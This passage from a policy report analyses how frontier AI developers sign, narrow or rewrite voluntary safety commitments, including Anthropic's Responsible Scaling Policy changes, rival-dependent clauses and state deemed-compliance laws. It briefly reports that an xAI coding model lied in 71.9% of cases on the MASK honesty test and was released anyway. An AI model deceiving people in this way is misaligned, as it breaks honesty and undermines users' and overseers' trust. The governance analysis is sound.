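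All eight American developers signed the Seoul commitments, and five of them have also agreed to testing by CAISI. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would prefer the Seoul commitments, which involve no inspection, but CAISI may never have made an offer to the other three, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It has limited staff and might reasonably have started with the developers whose models seemed most capable.

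Agreeing to tests also did not protect Anthropic from harsher measures. It had been working with the centre for almost two years when, on 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using the company's Mythos and Fable models.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu

Zhipu was one of the original signatories at Seoul. The UK government emphasized that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. METR's list also includes two other Chinese developers, Minimax and 01.AI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

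DeepSeek's absence may not reflect a decision by the company, since it was little known outside China in May 2024 and the hosts may not have thought of it. Alibaba's absence is a little more suggestive of a deliberate choice. Minimax and 01.AI joined after the summit, and Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, presumably could have asked to join too. Whether anyone approached Alibaba is unknown.

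It is unconfirmed whether any of the three developers signed the Chinese industry association's commitments of December 2024. A developer that signed these but not the Seoul commitments would have chosen a domestic forum over an international one. It may have wanted more lenient terms, or it may have acted out of ordinary national loyalty. The Chinese commitments also ask companies to test models before release, so they aren't obviously an easy option.

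The EU codes are different because developers don't need an invitation to sign them. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the first by emailing a completed form to the AI Office. None of the three Chinese developers is on either list, although Europeans can download their models. Zhipu is the most interesting of the three because it accepted the Seoul text but didn't sign the stricter European one. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't known to have signed any of the texts in the table, so they don't support the claim that developers choose the weakest commitment. They may make few commitments abroad.

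### Other explanations for the pattern

Lower compliance costs best explain why some developers signed the EU code in full. The savings are worth a lot to a business that sells models across Europe, and they even explain why Google would sign a document it disliked. But Meta turned down the same savings in 2025, so they can't have outweighed every other consideration.

Fear of copyright lawsuits is a less convincing explanation. It could explain why xAI refused the copyright chapter, since a developer that expects to be sued over its training data may not want to promise anything about copyright. But by the summer of 2025, authors, publishers or artists had also sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and all four signed that chapter. Nor would this fear have stopped Meta from signing the safety chapter.

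Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a model is public, its developer can't monitor how people use it or take it back, so the EU code's provisions on monitoring after release are harder to meet. The AI Act also exempts some openly released models from part of its documentation duties, so their developers have less to gain from signing. This is probably the best innocent explanation for these developers' absence from the code. Mistral is a counterexample, because it also publishes model weights and it signed the whole code. But Mistral is French, and a quarrel with the Commission would harm it more than it would harm Meta.

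Governments may have pushed developers both toward signing and away from it. Weeks after Meta's refusal, Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* described the administration as fighting the company's battles around the world. Meta may have expected Washington's help in any dispute with Brussels. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had the same government's support and still signed. The pressure must have been more direct at the White House lunch, where the president was in the room and his name was on the document. Yet Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, counted only six company signatures among many guests, so it was possible to attend without signing.

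A developer's type of business may explain whether it signed the code better than its presence in the European market does, since Meta has an enormous number of European users and didn't sign. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to models to other companies, which need documentation to meet their own legal duties. A provider that has signed the code can reassure those customers. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and had given its main models away, so it had fewer business customers to reassure. This explanation fits all the full signatories and most of the companies that didn't sign, but it is a conjecture based on their business models, and no company has given it as a reason.

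### What twelve companies can show

Twelve cases are enough to reject the claim that frontier developers as a group choose the weakest commitments, because six developers signed all of the strictest text when they could have declined it.

These cases are too few to establish or rule out a milder tendency. Three developers signed the Seoul text but not the EU safety chapter. If a developer that signs only one of the two is equally likely to pick either, all three would pick the Seoul text by chance one time in eight, which is far too often for the pattern to be convincing. Adding more companies would help, but there are few other frontier developers to add.

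The twelve companies also don't decide independently. They compete for the same customers, employ many of the same advisers and know what the others are about to sign. Six of them signed a draft that one of their chief executives had circulated, so those signatures carry less information than six separate decisions would. A statistical test that treated each company's decision as independent would overstate the evidence.

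Comparing one company's decisions over time avoids some of these difficulties, because its size, business and home government stay roughly the same. Meta's two answers to the European Commission are more informative than a count of the signatures in the table, and they suggest that the cost of complying with the particular text mattered. They don't show whether Meta thought the general-purpose code was badly written or just expensive to follow. To find out, outsiders would need to see how Meta complies with the AI Act without the code, but its submissions to the AI Office aren't public.

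## Signing part of a code, narrowing it, or rewriting it later

Some AI developers have promised less than a list of signatories suggests. They signed only part of a text, signed a text that covered few of their models, or later rewrote the safety framework on which their promise depended. These rewrites did not always favour the company.

### xAI's single chapter

In July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code but not the other two chapters. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach". In its announcement, xAI directed that accusation at the copyright rules in particular and called other requirements harmful to innovation without identifying them.

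The AI Act already requires xAI to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who reserve their rights. Signatories to the more specific copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect data from the web, to keep their crawlers off known piracy sites, and to obey the machine-readable instructions that owners use to refuse such collection. They also promise to take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works and to name a contact for complaints.

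The transparency chapter mostly consists of a form based on a European Commission template. A company records the model's size and design, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. It keeps the form up to date, passes part of it to businesses that build on the model, and gives the rest to the AI Office on request.

To meet the same legal duties by other means, xAI could, for instance, write technical documentation in its own format, or adopt a copyright policy without a complaints contact and argue that the Act requires no more. It would still have to publish the training data summary that the Act requires of every provider.

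A company that only wanted to avoid work would have made the opposite choice. Many consider the safety chapter the most demanding of the three because of its outside evaluators and its deadlines for reporting incidents, whereas a company that already has the information can fill in a form fairly easily. But xAI already owed a safety framework under the Seoul commitments, so the chapter added less work than it otherwise would have. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

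xAI may also have accepted the demanding safety chapter because it lets a company define its own risk tiers, and so decide much of what it is promising. The copyright chapter has fixed rules that a website owner can check against server records. This difference would explain why xAI didn't sign the copyright chapter, but it would explain the transparency chapter only if xAI particularly disliked describing its training data, which it has not said.

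### Whose frontier counts

The scope of the White House commitments became stricter for later signatories. The promises that seven companies made in July 2023 applied to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The text that eight more companies signed that September applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Suppose a single score measured a model's power, the best model on the market scored 100, and one company's best scored 60. If that company built a model that scored 70, only the September wording would cover it. Under the July wording, the company could go on to build models at 80, 90 and 100 without its promises about new models taking effect. For a company whose best model is also the best on the market, the two wordings cover the same models.

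The September group included Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, none of which had the most powerful model on the market. Under the July wording, they would have promised almost nothing about testing their next models. The newcomers' text was therefore stricter than the leaders' text, at least for companies without the most powerful model.

The September wording also has a gap. Suppose a leading company has an unreleased model with an overall power of 120, then builds a cheaper one at 110 to sell. The July wording covers the cheaper model because it is more powerful than anything on the market, but the September wording arguably doesn't, because the company has already built a more powerful one. Neither version includes a way to measure overall power, so in practice each company decides whether a new model qualifies.

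### Thresholds that companies write themselves

Because Seoul's signatories set their own thresholds, their frameworks vary widely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers, all Seoul signatories, as they stood in December 2025. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and misalignment.

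Frameworks that cover the same danger can have different thresholds. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. On a natural reading, Meta's comparison includes whatever other developers have already released.

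The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 20% can with a rival's public model, and 22% can with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points over the 2021 baseline, which might well cross a threshold, but only two over the rival's model, which probably would not. A company that compares its models with its rivals' current ones will therefore measure less added danger from its own models as its rivals' models improve.

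The frameworks also differ on when to stop, although the Seoul promise covers both development and deployment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon's and xAI's had conditions only for deployment, Nvidia's only for development, and Cohere's for neither. A company could still stop without a written condition, but half of the twelve frameworks left out part of the main Seoul promise.

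After writing a threshold, a company also has to decide which of its models it applies to. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, described three disputes over this decision.

- xAI's August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
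- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics believed that this rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods.
- The same month Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones.

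xAI's case is the most damaging. It had set a numerical limit, and it made the exception only when a model failed. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, since companies do write ambiguous rules by accident, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide what the rule meant before the model went on sale.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. It sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both if it became able to build models before it could meet the safety level they required. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to the British government, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

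The early revisions kept the pause but loosened other requirements. On 15 October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing. It also admitted that it had finished one round three days late. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

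On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its third level of security had to stop, leaving out employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that theft by a few insiders would add little. That may be correct, but Anthropic first applied the third level to a model that same month, so it relaxed the standard just as it had to start meeting it. In the May version, Anthropic still plainly promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required security.

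On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND study that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels in a way that was easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

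The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations on its own. It conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

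The political analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would insist on it. Gallagher thinks that prediction has come true. She agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it bound only one company, but she concludes that the law should bind every company and that none should be free to weaken its promises.

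Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a stronger reason for the change than the general appeal to competition. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to them could have forced a ruinous pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, a binding promise to pause may make a company's risk assessments less honest. Independent assessors would be another remedy, and Anthropic could have used them without dropping the promise.

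#### What remains of the promise

The 2026 policy still requires delay in some cases, but most of these requirements depend on what competitors do. The first two rows below apply only to "highly capable" models, and the last row follows from the gap between the others.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
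| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, with no duty to delay |
| The race is close and one competitor is careless | No duty to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

A promise would matter most in the case in the last row, which one careless competitor is enough to cause. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

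Anthropic also changed the meaning of "highly capable". For AI research, a model reaches that level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 the company specified that it would not count cases where AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was steady or slowing. It reasoned that such progress might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway improvement.

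This definition soon mattered in practice. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This does not show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because METR looked at one kind of task over one year, while the policy covers capabilities in general and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. But the estimate shows how much can depend on the choice of measure, which Anthropic makes.

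Anthropic has a second framework, which California's SB 53 obliges it to follow and which it published shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher objected that Anthropic could have used its detailed scaling policy for this purpose, but instead wrote a thinner document with risk tiers and no binding safeguards. Anthropic says the scaling policy should stay focused on the worst risks, and that separate documents can deal with legal requirements. Separate documents do help keep the policy focused, but they also mean that the more ambitious promises carry less legal risk for Anthropic.

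Anthropic's commitments elsewhere still apply after Version 3.0. Its Seoul promise to stop has no exception for careless rivals. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy under which Anthropic might continue because others do, unless it defines intolerable risk relative to the risk rivals have already caused. Anthropic also remains a full signatory of the EU code. Both texts let it judge for itself whether a risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can question that judgement under the EU code.

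### Rival clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The second version (April 2025) rates the model's capabilities instead. OpenAI may deploy a model with "High" capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. The second version is not clearly weaker, since the first also let safeguards lower a model's rating.

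The second version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

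In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In the second version, published in February 2025, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It gave a reason similar to OpenAI's, that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer has them. But Google DeepMind's clause lacks OpenAI's conditions, so the company could act on it without announcing that it had.

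In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, leaving it to its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies faced much the same competition, so competition alone can't explain both decisions.

Meta firmly promised in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. METR found that sentence still in the framework ten months later. Meta has less need for a separate clause about rivals, because its thresholds depend on what a model would "uniquely" make possible. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's version may never count as critical.

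| Company | Earlier promise | How rivals now affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: duties to delay depend on its lead or on rivals' safety |
| OpenAI | December 2023: withhold or stop above set risk levels | April 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival lacks them, on stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold, or take further precautions | February 2025: adoption may depend on others adopting similar measures |
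| Meta | February 2025: stop if critical risk remains | Built into its thresholds from the start |

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some risks. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a known weapon, withholding a second model with the same ability protects few people. The reasoning is weaker for security or loss of control, because a second stolen or uncontrollable model adds a separate danger.

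One company's clause could also trigger another's. Suppose two developers have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and a third enters at 6. The first, under OpenAI's rule, could drop to 7. The second, if it has promised only to match the rest of the industry, might then follow. OpenAI's condition would keep it from having the weakest safeguards, but not from lowering them as others do. A company would also have to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, often with little information, and would have a commercial interest in judging them weak.

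### The training run that Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects.

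No forum required this, since even the Seoul commitments and the EU code leave such decisions to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral". He also ruled out a general halt as impossible and undesirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Developers had previously paused after something went wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of leading developers then signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited the letter with later pauses at OpenAI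 and Anthropic. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused the November delay.

It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. One day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but it does not support the view that investors punish every delay.

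The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this estimate slightly too low. He expected a larger effect from another measure Amodei announced, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

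Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute such small effects to researchers carrying on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so they don't confirm each other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14-day offer as inadequate and argued that development should stop altogether.

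These forecasts estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, but delaying them was not Anthropic's main stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived only days later than it otherwise would have. Outsiders would need to know what the company improved in that time to judge this.

They would also need to know whether the pause delayed anything. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that somebody would blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's,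 so they may be able to settle the question if the company lets them publish what they find.

The delay is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic weakened its policy in February because it would never accept a delay. But it doesn't replace the old promise. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could compare the company's safeguards with its own rules and argue that a pause was due. In November 2026, Anthropic chose the timing, length and conditions of the delay, and it could have started training on schedule without breaking any commitment outsiders could cite.

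## Citing one framework to be excused from another

A developer can use its existing commitments to avoid new requirements, even if it has kept all of those commitments. When a legislature or another forum proposes a requirement, the company can point to a commitment it already has on the same subject and ask the authority to count it towards the new requirement. The authority may accept, refuse or add conditions. If it accepts, the result is a deemed-compliance rule, which treats a company as meeting one set of requirements because it meets, or has merely joined, another.

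A developer's request to be excused from one framework because it follows another is often reasonable. Many countries let visitors drive on a foreign licence because their home country has already tested them. But the local police can still stop those visitors for speeding, and countries don't accept a signed promise to drive well in place of a licence.

### OpenAI's letter to California

On 11 August 2025, while California's legislators were still working on SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to consider frontier developers compliant with its requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week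 earlier that it would sign the code, and it had also agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing office, evaluate its models. It would therefore have satisfied California under the proposed rule without doing anything more.

Lehane gave three main reasons. First, the EU code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", so state rules would duplicate it. Second, some tests need sensitive information and national security specialists, which federal agencies have and a state does not, so a state that cares about safety should encourage developers to work with those agencies. Third, Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American rivals. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers. OpenAI (2025) repeated the request in a public post the next day, this time putting the federal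 agreement ahead of the EU code.

The argument about duplication has since gained some support. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that addressed both California's law and the EU code, CIO Dive reported, so the two sets of requirements evidently overlap a good deal. But if one document can address much of both, complying with both also costs less than the letter implied, even with separate reports and deadlines.

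The point about expertise is sound, but it only justifies excusing developers from tests run by California, and the state had not planned any. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which officials can enforce without security clearances. The argument about China depends on how much the rules conflict, and Lehane gave no example of a conflict between the EU code and California's proposals.

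### Why signing is not enough

nomadsvagabonds (2025), in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique on Substack, attributes several sentences to Lehane that aren't in his letter. Its central distinction holds without them. Under harmonisation, authorities agree on definitions and cut repeated paperwork, but each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, joining one framework removes a company from the reach of the other. OpenAI used the language of harmonisation and asked for substitution.

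The EU does not treat a signature as compliance with the AI Act, so California would have given a European signature more weight than the European Commission does.

The EU code's content made it a reasonable candidate to stand in for SB 53. It goes further than SB 53 on risks and outside evaluation, but it is weaker on publication and whistleblower protection, which are both central to the Californian law. A developer could send its full framework to the AI Office, publish little or nothing, and still count as compliant in California, where the law was meant to let the public read the framework.

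The federal route was much weaker. CAISI's agreements concern tests of what models can do, mainly in areas that affect national security. Results may be classified, California can't enforce the agreements, and outsiders can't read their terms. The state would therefore have excused developers from publishing their safety practices because of an agreement it might never have seen. A developer could also have picked whichever route required less. Meta, for example, could have refused the EU code and still qualified if CAISI had offered it an agreement.

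Lehane may have meant "sign" as shorthand for signing and then complying. His letter was three pages long and left legislators to fill in the details, and OpenAI wrote in its post about having companies "adhere to" federal and global guidelines. But the request as worded required only a signature or an agreement, and OpenAI later backed a bill based on much the same idea.

### A liability shield in Illinois

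SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* from February 2026, would protect a developer from liability if a model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways such as the use of a biological weapon. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model.

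A developer that has written a broadly similar protocol can instead be deemed to have met these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU code or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The bill's drafters tightened the letter's formula by requiring the federal agreement to give the agency access to models, help it evaluate them, and allow it to release information about evaluations of models already on the market.

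The bill's drafters did not require the developer to do what it had agreed to. On a literal reading, a developer that wrote a protocol, agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements and then ignored both could still claim the shield. A court might resist that reading, particularly if the developer had been reckless. But the drafters knew how to write a stricter rule, because another clause recognises the laws of other states only if the developer "is in compliance" with them. The bill would also lapse once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements", even if these were less strict.

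PPC Land, citing Wired, said the bill would probably apply to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI supported it. Anthropic opposed it, though it would have benefited from the same liability shield, and its head of state policy objected to a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reported.

### The clauses that three states enacted

California, New York and Illinois all chose a stricter form of deemed compliance. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes the same steps in all three laws. A state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer files a declaration to rely on it. The developer counts as compliant with the matching state requirements for as long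 as it complies with the federal ones, and a violation of the federal requirements is also a violation of state law.

Under California's statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, "may" designate a federal text as an alternative. The text must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that has declared its intention to rely on the federal text is deemed compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. The office must cancel the designation if the text stops qualifying.

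The clause covers only incident reporting. A developer in California must still publish and follow its safety framework, whatever it has agreed with the federal government. The EU code can't qualify, because only federal texts can. By signing SB 53 the month after OpenAI's letter, Newsom accepted the general idea of recognition but almost none of what the company had asked for. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the clause.

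New York's clause is also limited to incident reports, according to Morrison Foerster. Illinois went further in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The version that passed the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires, rather than permits, the agency to designate qualifying federal texts. It also lets a developer satisfy the whole Act, including the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits, by complying with those texts.

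Illinois set stricter conditions for the exemption. A federal text must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's, and it must require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlighted the audit condition, which the other two states lack.

None of the conditions in the broad Illinois clause mentions whistleblowers, so a federal text could qualify without protecting them, and a developer might then argue that it had complied with the entire Act. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), reads the clause as covering only the "corresponding requirements", which would leave the whistleblower provisions in force. That seems the better reading, but no court has had reason to decide the question.

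| Rule | What can count | What it excuses | If the developer breaks the other framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter | Signing the EU code, or a federal safety agreement | State requirements in general | Not addressed |
| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | A safety protocol, plus agreement to EU requirements or federal testing | Conditions for the liability shield | Not addressed |
| California and New York laws | A federal standard that the state has designated | Incident reporting | The developer breaks state law |
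| Illinois law (SB 315) | A designated federal standard that also requires audits | Incident reporting, frameworks and audits | The developer breaks state law |

### One developer under two rules

Suppose a developer that sells its models in Europe and California signs the EU code in January. In March it loses control of a model, and someone is seriously injured as a result. The code and California's law would each give the developer 15 days to report this, but it tells nobody.

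Under the letter's rule, California had accepted the January signature as compliance. The AI Office could investigate if it learned of the incident, and the Commission could fine the company for breaches of the AI Act. California's attorney general would have no case, because the developer had done the one thing state law required. Lehane proposed no way for the state to withdraw recognition from a signatory that broke the code.

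Under California's law as passed, signing the EU code doesn't excuse the developer from the state's deadline, because the code isn't a federal text. The developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for missing that deadline.

A federal standard would be a closer comparison. Suppose a federal agency had issued one with the same 15-day deadline, California had designated it, and the developer had declared that it would rely on that standard. The developer would then have violated the federal standard, and therefore California's law, by staying silent. California's attorney general could have acted even if the federal government did nothing.

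Both rules would have excused the developer from a second report if it had reported on time, but they differ in what happens when a developer breaks its commitment.

California's rule also has a practical weakness, because the federal standard does not have to require reports to the state. If a developer reported only to a federal agency, or failed to report when it should have, California might not know. The state could still punish a breach, but it would lose its usual way of finding one unless the agency shared its reports or an employee spoke up.

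### Whether a voluntary accord could qualify

All three states recognise federal guidance as well as laws, and guidance is often voluntary. In California it is enough that a document "states" suitable standards. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable under California law, because a developer that declares its reliance on the guidance breaks state law when it departs from it. Under these clauses, a voluntary text is no worse than a binding one if its standards are strict and clear enough to breach.

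The September 2026 Accord would still fail. A one-page pact between the president and six companies is probably not a guidance document. More importantly, all three states require incident reporting, but the Accord's four layers, as listed in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), include no such duty.

A federal agency could write guidance that built on the Accord and added incident reporting. If the deadlines matched California's, the guidance might qualify there, even if the rest of it were weak. Illinois would be harder to satisfy. According to Morrison Foerster, its final law normally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, not the 15 days listed in CSIS's comparison. Its audit requirements are also stricter than the Accord's, whose signatories promised only an independent auditor or evaluator.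 In Illinois, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must review it every year. The developer can't make payment depend on the result and must publish a redacted copy of the report.

The federal reviews that began with the June 2026 executive order are another candidate. Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily and that the government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. A state could designate the review framework only if it also contains rules for reporting what goes wrong after release.

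These clauses still let officials decide what "substantially equivalent" means. A state agency under political pressure could approve a federal standard with a longer deadline or a narrower definition of an incident. The designation would at least be public, so critics could challenge it, whereas they would be unable to examine a private agreement between a developer and CAISI.

### The Accord as an argument against legislation

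On the day the Accord was signed, politicians used it as a reason for Congress to hold back. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "layers of internal and external review", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any bill. When a reporter asked President Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

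The Accord's text does not support the argument that it makes legislation unnecessary. Its signatories accepted that it might eventually be sensible to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", which endorses legislation, though weakly. The word "these" may matter more, because a law that codified only the Accord's steps would not require incident reports or published frameworks. Legislators who started from the Accord might end up with a weaker law than California already has.

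A bill that went further failed in the Senate the same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass it, a procedure that any one senator can block. His bill would have:

- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls;
- given the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release;
- required developers to have safety plans;
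- required them to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Roll Call did not report that he mentioned the Accord. Cruz was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

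The Accord was not to blame for the defeat. The senators were debating while the executives were at lunch, and the White House released the text only later that day. Congress was also stuck well before then. Johnson had told CNN on 13 September that he favoured a "partnership" with AI companies, and two days later Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that legislators had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. The Accord gave people who already opposed new laws an agreement to cite in their favour.

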